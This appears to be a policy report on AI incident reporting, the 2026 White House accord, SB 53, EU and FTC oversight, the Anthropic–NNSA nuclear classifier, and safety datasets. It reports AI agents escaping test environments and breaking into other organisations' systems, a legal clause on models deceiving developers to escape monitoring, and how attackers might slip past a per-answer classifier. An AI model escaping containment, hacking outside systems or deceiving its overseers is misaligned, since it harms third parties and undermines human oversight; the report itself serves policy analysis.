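The next major set of promises to the White House did not adopt this idea. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

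The accord asks each company for four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior and makes sure that they do not hack other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the auditors' reports and is to "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

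All of these reports stay with the company or its auditor. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) carries most of the accord's text, as published by the news agency ANI. Nothing in that text obliges a signatory to give the government data, incident reports or audit results. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, but the published text gives officials no role in those meetings. It describes the controls as a source of confidence for each company, its customers and the public. The 2026 accord therefore provides for less sharing with government than the 2023 commitments, which at least named governments among the recipients.

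The deadlines the companies accepted in December came out of a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan points out that no deadline applies to the audits themselves. The public will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor if the company names it, but the company does not have to publish the auditor's findings.

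The federal government has a separate channel for receiving information about new models. An order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government review of the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares it to the compulsory Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked in January 2025. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials and leading companies met in August to settle how the system would work, but that the government kept the resulting framework private and smaller AI companies were unhappy about it.

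In a letter dated 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. In 2023 outsiders could read the companies' promises and look for evidence that they had been kept. Outsiders cannot read this framework, so they cannot check it the way Wang and her colleagues checked the 2023 promises.

### Compulsory reporting

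California made some reporting mandatory through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred.

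The Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the Act limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it counts if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

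This definition soon proved too narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. Under this definition, a developer whose agent breaks into another company's computers probably has nothing to report if nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, even though the agent has plainly escaped control. The public learned of these hacks because companies chose to disclose them.

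Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to draw up new safety rules. The order revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

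The European Union's AI Act covers a broader range of incidents. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A hack that exposed many people's private records could qualify even if it injured no one. The accompanying code of practice sets a deadline of two to fifteen days for the first report, depending on the harm.

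The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers. Coverage is still disputed because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which agents escaped.

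In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can get records more directly. It enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices and can demand documents and testimony from a company it is investigating. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

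| Route | What starts it | Who receives the material | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC subpoena | An investigation by the agency | FTC investigators | A court order to comply |

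A subpoena can require a company to hand over the emails, logs and test results behind its incident reports, as well as records of events it decided not to report. No voluntary agreement so far has come as close to giving a US agency the developers' own records of failure. But the FTC is looking for breaches of consumer law, so its lawyers may not ask the questions a safety researcher would. Federal law also limits what the agency can share from the documents it collects.

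Official counts of reports are scarce. SB 53 exempts individual reports from public records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Article 55 of the European law places reports under confidentiality rules and does not require the Commission to disclose how many it has received. Compulsory reports can therefore be as hidden from the public as voluntary ones, although the authority that receives compulsory reports can check them and punish false ones.

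The available figures do not measure how many incidents AI developers have not disclosed. Bloomberg Government reported that AI incidents in a database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

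### Does disclosure invite investigation?

The events of 2026 seem at first to justify companies' fear that admitting a failure will bring an investigation. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic disclosed a further incident in September. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Anthropic has warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

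The link to the European inquiries is fairly clear, since they concern the kind of incident that the two companies disclosed. The link to the FTC investigation is weaker, because although it began in the summer, around the time of the disclosures, it also covers privacy policies, which have little to do with escaped agents. Meta also disclosed an incident, but the European investigations that Bloomberg described concern only Anthropic and OpenAI, which does not fit the argument well. Size, the seriousness of the incident or the number of cases may have mattered more than the disclosure itself.

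The intrusions might have become public even if the companies had said nothing. The agents had entered other organisations' computers, and those organisations could have noticed the intrusion, traced it and gone to the authorities or the press. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake-detection company, told Bloomberg Government that cybersecurity problems "tend to become public" in the end. A developer found to have hidden a break-in would face the same investigation, plus questions about the concealment.

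Whether a company discloses an incident or hides it depends on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose disclosure leads to an investigation that costs the company $4 million, and being caught hiding the incident costs $10 million. The expected cost of hiding it is $8 million if the chance of discovery is 80%, but only $1 million if the chance is 10%. A company that considers only cost would disclose the incident if the chance of discovery were above 40% and hide it if the chance were lower.

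An agent's attack on another organisation is probably well above that point, while a failed escape attempt inside the developer's own systems is far below it, because only the company's staff and contractors know about it. Fear of investigation therefore probably has little effect on whether companies report incidents with outside victims, but a large effect on whether they report near misses. The disclosures of 2026 are weak evidence that companies would also volunteer incidents that nobody else can see.

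Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that incident reporting could also expose companies to lawsuits. He thought sweeping requirements would produce a lot of useless information, and preferred a narrow focus on critical incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, argued that a well-designed system would lower the risk of lawsuits. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of reporting incidents and learning from others' reports would help it do so.

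Jeanmarie's argument works for a company that fixed the problem it reported, but if the company left the flaw in place, the same record would show that it knew. Legal protection for reports would reduce the fear of creating such evidence, and Congress has given some protection to companies that share cyber threat data. SB 53 offers much less, because although it keeps reports from the public, state officials can pass them to other agencies, and the state's attorney general enforces the Act.

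Those who favour compulsion reply that protections and incentives work only on companies already inclined to share information. According to CGTN (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the June order by saying that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". He wanted the government to be able to block the release of systems that threaten national security. The study of the 2023 commitments partly supports this view, since 14 of the 16 signatories had published no evidence that met its test for sharing with government. Disclosure can also put companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer the Commission's questions, while a competitor that had similar failures but disclosed nothing may never hear from it.

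Companies that don't report can also hurt responsible ones. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. On this view, a responsible developer has a commercial reason to want a reporting mandate that binds its competitors.

A reporting mandate still depends on someone discovering violations. In the example, a fine for failing to report adds to the cost of getting caught. If discovery is only 10% likely, the fine has to exceed 30, over seven times the cost of the investigation, before silence costs more than disclosure. California's limit of $1 million per violation is small for a company that earns billions. The European limit is much higher, at $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

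Raising the chance of discovery to 40% would achieve the same result without a fine. SB 53 raises it somewhat by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The auditors due under the White House accord could raise it further, since they will presumably see internal test results that no regulator receives, but under the accord they will report to the company's board.

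## A nuclear-risk classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear agency

Officials usually want to learn something that an AI company knows, but with nuclear weapons the company lacks the knowledge, because much of the information needed to tell a student's question about uranium from a bomb designer's is a government secret. In the United States, the experts on that information work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile.

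NNSA staff began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in April 2024. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at NNSA, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for such work and spoke of a "national security imperative" to test what AI might reveal. In August 2025 the partners announced that they had built a classifier that reads conversations with Claude and flags those that look like attempts to develop a nuclear weapon.

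### Two barriers

Developers usually build a classifier by collecting thousands of real conversations, having experts label each one harmful or harmless, and training a program to reproduce the labels. Neither partner could do its part, because NNSA had to keep the facts that make certain questions alarming classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic considered working around these restrictions harder than any technical problem in the project.

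Security clearances for a few Anthropic employees would probably not have been enough. The classifier has to run on the company's own systems, where other staff maintain it, and a program built directly on classified facts could reveal those facts.

### From indicators to a working classifier

NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then used what they learned to write a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it and build on it, so the agency shared its judgement about which conversations matter without revealing the secret facts behind it.

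Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter. To test it without real conversations, they took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300.

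Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on their comments and repeated the process. NNSA could help build the classifier this way without reading any user's conversation or showing Anthropic classified material.

It is less clear how fully Anthropic separated training from testing. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used the artificial prompts for both, while Anthropic describes them only as test cases. A classifier usually does better on examples its makers have already used to correct it, so if Anthropic reused prompts from one round to the next, the final score would overstate how well the classifier handles new ones.

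### What the test can establish

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. It labeled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Anthropic's account does not give the split between harmful and benign prompts, but it can be calculated from the error rates. The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so about 73% of all prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would be harmful and about 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

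The classifier flagged none of the 80 benign nuclear conversations in the test, but that is a small sample from which to conclude that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of such conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test makes a very high false-alarm rate unlikely, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1% from zero.

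That difference becomes large when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose the classifier reads a million conversations, of which 20 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. At the detection rate in Anthropic's test, it catches 19 of them. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, determines how many others come with them:

| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous conversations flagged | Share of flags that are dangerous |
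|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 19 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19 | 66% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 53 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, which would take up their time and intrude on people who did nothing wrong. If the company blocked flagged conversations automatically, it would turn away a thousand legitimate users to stop 19 dangerous requests. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the classifier because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.998% of the time. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need to run the classifier on about 30,000 harmless conversations and get no false alarms.

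The table overstates the number of false alarms, because most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics, and a nuclear classifier should almost never flag a request for a recipe. Suppose only 1,000 of the million conversations touch on nuclear subjects, 20 of them dangerous. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 3.7% of the other 980, it would produce only about 36 false alarms alongside its 19 correct ones, which a small team could review. But the number of false alarms depends on what people are talking about. If a war made harmless nuclear conversations ten times as common, false alarms would rise to about 360 with no increase in dangerous conversations.

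### Real conversations

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had brought nuclear weapons into the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second stage called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context made it clear that people were discussing current affairs.

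A second stage is a sensible answer to the problem in the table. If it removed 95% of false alarms and kept every true one, the 1,000 harmless flags in the second row would fall to 50. But in its account, Anthropic gives only examples of the stage's success. It does not say how many conversations the classifier screened, how many it flagged or how many of those flags were correct, so outsiders cannot calculate a false-positive rate for real use.

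The evidence that the classifier catches real threats is also thin. Anthropic reports that it found concerning content once deployed, but the example given is a set of prompts from the company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses. They were doing routine tests and did not know the classifier was running, so this was a fair blind trial and better evidence than the artificial test. But red teamers write deliberately alarming prompts, which someone trying to avoid notice would not do.

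The importance of the missed 5.2% depends on how the company uses flags. If it uses them to find suspicious users, a person who asks several dangerous questions has several chances of being caught, and the classifier would miss three in a row only about once in 7,000 times. If the company relies on the classifier to block each answer, repetition helps the attacker, who has about a 66% chance of getting at least one of 20 questions past it. Both figures assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely because someone who finds a wording that works will use it again. Anthropic presents the classifier as part of its system for identifying misuse, which is the more favourable of the two uses.

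Little of what the classifier finds seems to go back to the government. Anthropic describes sending NNSA the results for artificial prompts, but doesn't mention sending the number of real conversations that the classifier flagged or that reviewers judged dangerous. Without these counts, NNSA, like the testing institutes, doesn't learn how often people attempt misuse.

### Who checked the results

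All the performance figures come from Anthropic, which also wrote the test prompts and ran the classifier. NNSA validated the labels and has far more expertise than an ordinary outside reviewer, but it helped design the tool and had its own reasons to want the project to succeed. Independent researchers would need the indicators and prompts to repeat the test, but publishing those would show attackers what to avoid. Nuclear experts who had no part in the project could provide a more practical check by writing new prompts, keeping them secret, and publishing only the classifier's score.

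They would also need a standard to judge the score against. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on military uses of AI that predates the classifier's announcement, argues that the models behind chatbots should meet the same established risk thresholds as other safety-critical systems. It warns of a "race to the bottom" in how governments and companies evaluate them. Part of this criticism also applies to a chatbot filter, even though it is not a weapons system. Anthropic's account doesn't mention the partners setting a target for missed or false detections before the test, and the company judged for itself that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance".

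The artificial prompts are also limited because they came from examples and indicators that NNSA could share. If some dangerous line of questioning is recognisable only to a person who knows a classified fact, the agency may have had to leave it out. Neither the classifier nor the test would then cover it, and the test score would not reveal the omission. Anthropic cannot estimate the size of this gap, but NNSA could measure it by running secret prompts through a copy of the classifier on its own systems and reporting only the share it missed.

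### Other developers and other dangers

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for other developers, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. Anthropic was less clear about what they would receive. It wrote of making "these resources" available, but also of other companies building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", which suggests that each might need its own arrangement with the agency. NNSA prepared the indicators for Anthropic's team, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether a competitor could simply use the same ones.

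Anthropic also has not named, in its announcements, any developer that has adopted the classifier or built a similar one. Another company could have done so without announcing it, since developers gain little by publicizing how they detect misuse. On the public evidence, though, the sharing has reached only one company. If other chatbots of similar ability have weaker safeguards, someone Claude refuses or reports can try one of them.

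Anthropic also argues that such partnerships "can be replicated in other national security domains". Nuclear weapons are probably the easiest domain to start with. In the United States, one department holds most of the secret knowledge, so a company knows whom to ask. Few private users have a legitimate need for weapon designs, which makes harmful requests easier to tell from harmless ones. Neither partner had to give up much, since NNSA shared only what it had cleared for release and Anthropic supplied no record of a past failure that could embarrass it or help someone sue.

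Computer security lacks these advantages. Network defenders and attackers may both ask how to exploit the same flaw, and the expertise is spread across thousands of firms and independent researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) acknowledges that its cyber classifiers would still block some benign and borderline requests. Anthropic had reduced false positives since Fable 5, but it accepted the remaining ones as a safety margin because the model had become more capable. Biology falls in between, since much of the relevant knowledge is already published and the same laboratory methods can be used for medicine or a weapon. An agency could still write indicators for these fields, but experts would disagree more often about the labels.

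### After the break with Washington

When Anthropic later announced its part in the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI across American research institutions, it named the classifier as one of its past projects with the Energy Department. It also said it hoped to expand its work with the department.

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an agency spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and all its uses of the company's technology. Those uses went well beyond the classifier. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was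 available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people.

It is unclear what the review decided about the nuclear work. Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government had recovered by September, when it signed the White House accord. The treatment of nuclear risk has also changed in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, has a section on radiological and nuclear risks and measures the model against a combined threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The September card lists no nuclear section in its contents and applies thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only. Anthropic may simply have reorganised its policy, and the change of headings is no evidence that it switched the classifier off.

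After the order, Anthropic could keep using the indicators NNSA had already provided and the working classifier without further help from the agency, whereas Britain's testers needed fresh access to each new model. Updating them is harder, because new models and new ways of disguising a request will require new indicators, and Anthropic can't write those without people who know the classified facts.

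## Datasets requested for outside researchers in Britain and the United States

Anthropic could test its nuclear classifier on real conversations because it runs the chatbot. Many firms that build detection tools have no platform of their own. They sell software that finds grooming, hate speech, abuse images or encouragement of self-harm on other companies' services, and to build it they need examples held by those services, the police or charities.

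In January 2021 Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport launched the Online Safety Data Initiative to get better data to firms the government calls safety tech providers. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic research outside medicine, started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which supplies researchers with computing, models, software and data. Both programmes relied heavily on voluntary contributions from companies.

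### Why detection tools need records of harm

A tool can find copies of known illegal images by computing a hash, or short fingerprint, of each file and comparing it with a list of those images' hashes. Hashes can't identify conversations or new images. Developers need a classifier for those, with labelled examples to train it and fresh ones to measure how well it works.

Measurement was the more urgent problem. When the government consulted on its plans for online safety law, safety tech companies named test data as the biggest barrier to new products, according to the Online Safety Data Initiative's *New industry consortium launches to transform access to online harms data* (2021). Suppose a firm tests its classifier on 20 examples of grooming and it catches 18. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If it caught 1,800 out of 2,000, the range would shrink to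 about 89% to 91%. A platform comparing two products on 20 examples each would learn almost nothing about which is better.

Larger samples don't help if the labels conflict. The Online Safety Data Initiative's *Establishing our priorities* (2021) gives the example of extremism, which has no statutory definition in the UK, so each platform uses its own. Suppose two platforms each supply 1,000 posts, including 100 borderline cases of the same kind, which one platform labels extremist and the other labels acceptable. A classifier that treats similar posts alike will contradict 100 of the 2,000 labels, an error rate of 5%. The rate will stay at 5% even if both platforms send ten times as many posts of each kind.

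Examples can also be too clean. People upload blurred, badly lit and compressed pictures, and a classifier trained on sharp ones may miss the same content in a poor copy.

### What the British initiative built

The initiative had 15 months and £2.4 million from a Treasury fund for experiments in working across the public sector. The department hired the AI company Faculty and the digital consultancy PUBLIC to do the work with the safety tech industry's trade association. More than twenty organisations were to take part, including leading social media platforms.

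The Online Safety Data Initiative's *A longlist of data access solutions for safety tech developers* (2021) sets out 23 possible remedies, which the team drew up after interviewing nearly 70 organisations. Several would have opened closed datasets. For example, platforms could have put records into a shared repository, or let developers work on them inside a secure research environment. Others would have avoided the platforms by collecting donated data or generating artificial examples.

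The team chose more modest projects to build. PUBLIC's *Online Safety Data Initiative* (2021) describes a common set of categories for online harms, with a more detailed version for suicide and self-harm, and a test suite in which firms could run their models against a labelled dataset. The test suite met a need because firms could use it to show customers how their products performed, but it covered only suicide and self-harm at first. Neither project gave developers a platform's records to train on.

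Caution about security may explain part of this. The team had promised to take in no data until it had agreed privacy and security standards. This was sensible for material of this kind but used up some of a 15-month schedule. The department also appointed an outside evaluator, PA Consulting, to check spending, processes and quality (Online Safety Data Initiative, *Working with an Independent Evaluator*, 2021). When the government reviewed the field again several years later, its report cited an evaluation of a related grant scheme but no evaluation of this initiative.

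### The reviews of 2021, 2022 and 2025

PUBLIC reviewed the available data for the initiative in 2021 and 2022, and again for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published the results as *Data landscape review report 2024 to 2025* (2026). For the DSIT review, PUBLIC interviewed 13 people or organisations between 28 January and 5 March 2025, read more than 55 reports and articles, and ran an online survey. Six of the nine survey responses were relevant to data access.

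The numbers are small, and the sample leans towards one side of the argument. The 17 organisations DSIT thanks for their help are mostly safety tech firms, along with regulators, trade associations and a charity, and none is a large social media company. The finding that platforms are unwilling to share data therefore comes mainly from firms that want the data, and the platforms' reasons are reported second-hand. PUBLIC had also helped to run the initiative whose effects it was describing.

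The 2022 survey has a similar weakness. That December, 78% of the safety tech firms that replied were not taking part in any data sharing, and 56% were interested in doing so. At least 34% must have been in both groups, which suggests unmet demand. But DSIT does not give the number of replies, and there could have been as few as nine, since seven and five firms out of nine would produce these percentages.

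Still, the three reviews agree closely with each other, and their list of obstacles is specific enough to be useful.

The 2021 review found large gaps in the data for some kinds of harm. By 2022 firms wanted specific material more than they wanted more data, and those working on legal but harmful content had the most trouble finding it. Police forces and charities collect illegal images to remove them and identify victims, but few organisations have a similar reason to collect legal posts that encourage an eating disorder.

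Most datasets in the 2021 review contained only text. The 2025 review lists limited access to data combining text, audio, images and video as a new barrier, because AI models could by then use such combinations. One interviewee said that models could technically recognise grooming but that developers lacked the varied data to make them do it.

**Inconsistent documentation and categories**

In 2022 most firms used categories they had invented, and those relying on open datasets often had to relabel them by hand. Different classification standards were still a barrier in 2025, so the initiative's common categories had evidently not become the norm.

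Academic researchers can often use datasets whose licences exclude companies. Many start-ups begin with open data but then can't get the better, proprietary data they need to grow. One firm building a product to protect children had to license and pay for adult content to train its model. These costs and the work of preparing data have helped push some firms from child protection into more profitable work such as brand protection.

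Interviewees told PUBLIC that platforms treat their data as a competitive asset and share it when that suits their financial or regulatory interests. Platforms often know how common a given harm is on their services but are reluctant to say. A safety tech firm that serves several platforms may hold data from all of them but be unable to combine it because its contracts and data protection law forbid this.

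DSIT asked industry to open its data, but the government is also reluctant to share its own. British police and the National Crime Agency use a national database of child sexual abuse images, which would be among the best material for testing software that detects such images. Safety tech firms struggle to get access to such collections, for legal, policy and security reasons that DSIT considers largely justified.

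### What improved

DSIT reports more collaboration since 2022. In most of its examples, companies agreed to share hashes, labels or warnings but kept the underlying records. About 200 organisations use lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and catalogues child sexual abuse material. A pilot extended the foundation's hash list to Blipfoto, a small photo-sharing site that could not have met the usual cost and security requirements. Lantern, a programme that a technology industry group launched in late 2023, lets companies warn each other about accounts, keywords and hashes linked to child exploitation.

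These exchanges help platforms remove known material and find known offenders. They are much less useful to developers trying to detect something new, because nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash, and a warning doesn't show what a grooming conversation looks like.

Developers also no longer need a large training set for every task, because large language models can sort content into categories after seeing a few examples or none. DSIT counts this need among the barriers that the industry has partly resolved, and models have improved a great deal since PUBLIC held its interviews in early 2025. But developers still need realistic test data, the subject of the original complaint, to find out how often a model is wrong.

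Artificial data fills some of the gap. SafeToNet, a British firm, generates harmless pictures with poor lighting and blur so that its classifier learns not to flag such pictures by mistake. The firm has to prevent its generator from accidentally producing illegal images, so the method works best for making harmless examples. Several interviewees also found artificial data too perfect to replace real uploads.

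DSIT found "no change" in the availability of high-quality datasets, and its review records no dataset that a platform had newly released to developers. The one notable addition came from the government's Accelerated Capability Environment, a unit backed by the Home Office. After a 2024 deepfake detection competition whose participants would have liked more realistic material, the unit built a reusable "gold standard" dataset for testing detectors, including those that look for child abuse images.

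### From goodwill to legal powers

Some officials who work with voluntary sharing have concluded that it needs to be backed by law. Joe Cuddeford directs Smart Data Research UK, a public programme investing £30 million in services that give researchers access to company data. In *Private sector data and our AI future*, he argues that pilot projects have shown voluntary partnerships to be feasible and valuable, but that "there are limits to corporate goodwill". His example is a national map of underground pipes and cables. Every utility company stood to gain from a map that prevented accidents, yet it took an Act of Parliament to get all of them to contribute. He proposes requiring companies above a certain size to share anonymised datasets with accredited researchers.

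Parliament has since passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows the government to require online services to share data on safety matters with researchers, according to Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, an article on a technology industry site. Officials still had to turn this power into practical rules. The power was also written for researchers, so it may not help the commercial developers for whom the government set up its data initiative in 2021.

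### What companies gave the American pilot

NAIRR covers all AI research, including safety. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave NSF 90 days to start its pilot. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations as partners at the launch, and puts safe, secure and trustworthy AI first among the subjects the pilot would support.

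NSF has published what each partner committed during the pilot. The main private contributions fall into four groups:

| Type | Partner | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | NVIDIA | $24 million of cloud computing, as part of $30 million in overall support |
| Computing | Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to leading models |
| Computing | Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 research projects |
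| Computing | EleutherAI | 100,000 hours of processor time to train a scientific model |
| Models | OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects; up to $250,000 in access for historically Black and minority-serving institutions |
| Models | Anthropic | Access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change |
| Models | Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models |
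| Software | Datavant | $2.6 million in access to tools for linking records while protecting privacy, with staff expertise |
| Software | Weights & Biases | Free academic licences for its development platform |
| Software | Databricks | Access to its data-processing platform |
| Datasets | Allen Institute for AI | Dolma, a large open collection of text for training language models |
| Datasets | IBM | Datasets and benchmarks for evaluating AI safety and trust |
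| Datasets | Regenstrief Institute | Large clinical datasets drawn from health care |
| Datasets | Google | Public collections from its Kaggle and Data Commons services |

Seven partners put a dollar value on their commitments, for a total of about $57 million. NVIDIA and Microsoft account for $50 million of that, or 87%. Their actual share may be different, because several large offers have no stated dollar value and companies may have valued their services at what customers would pay.

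Researchers could already get most of this data. Dolma was open before the pilot began, Google contributed collections that were already public, and Amazon pointed users to more than 500 datasets in its existing open registry. IBM is the only company on the list that offered data specifically for AI safety, in the form of benchmarks. Benchmarks are usually sets of test questions with a scoring method, so IBM's could help a researcher compare models without showing how any IBM product had failed a customer.

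Public agencies offered data more readily than the companies did. Eight of the 13 federal agencies working with NSF on the programme promised datasets, including NASA, the weather and ocean agency NOAA, and the Department of Agriculture, which offered its farm census. The Food and Drug Administration offered datasets and test methods for judging the safety and performance of medical AI, which are closer to safety data than almost anything from the companies.

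### Why NSF did not ask for more

Times Higher Education's *US pushes AI research but defers big tech data demands* (2024) reported that companies could join the pilot without making new commitments to share their own data, and that NSF chose not to ask for any. Officials said they had only begun to outline the programme and thought it unwise to start with its most controversial question. They hoped that working with the companies would build enough trust to make the subject easier to address later.

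Relations between researchers and platforms were already poor. Facebook had disabled the accounts of a New York University team that studied political advertising on its site, and Twitter had sued a group that published research on hate speech on its platform. Laura Edelson, a member of the New York team, wanted Congress to make companies share data, but thought NSF, whose budget depends on a divided Congress, was in no position to confront them. Deen Freelon, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought a hard line might have made the companies withdraw.

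Brandi Geurkink, who leads a coalition of independent technology researchers, said that technology companies had repeatedly resisted or sabotaged voluntary efforts to give researchers data. Others pointed to Europe's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. If companies had to build that access for Europe, extending it to American researchers might require little more from them.

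NSF was reasonable to start cautiously. But because it made no request, the pilot can't show how companies would have responded to a modest one, such as a request for a sample of moderation decisions with the users' names removed.

### Safety projects and their data

The first call for proposals gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI and offered time on advanced computers. In May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35 projects. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that 27 would use NSF-funded systems and eight the Energy Department's.

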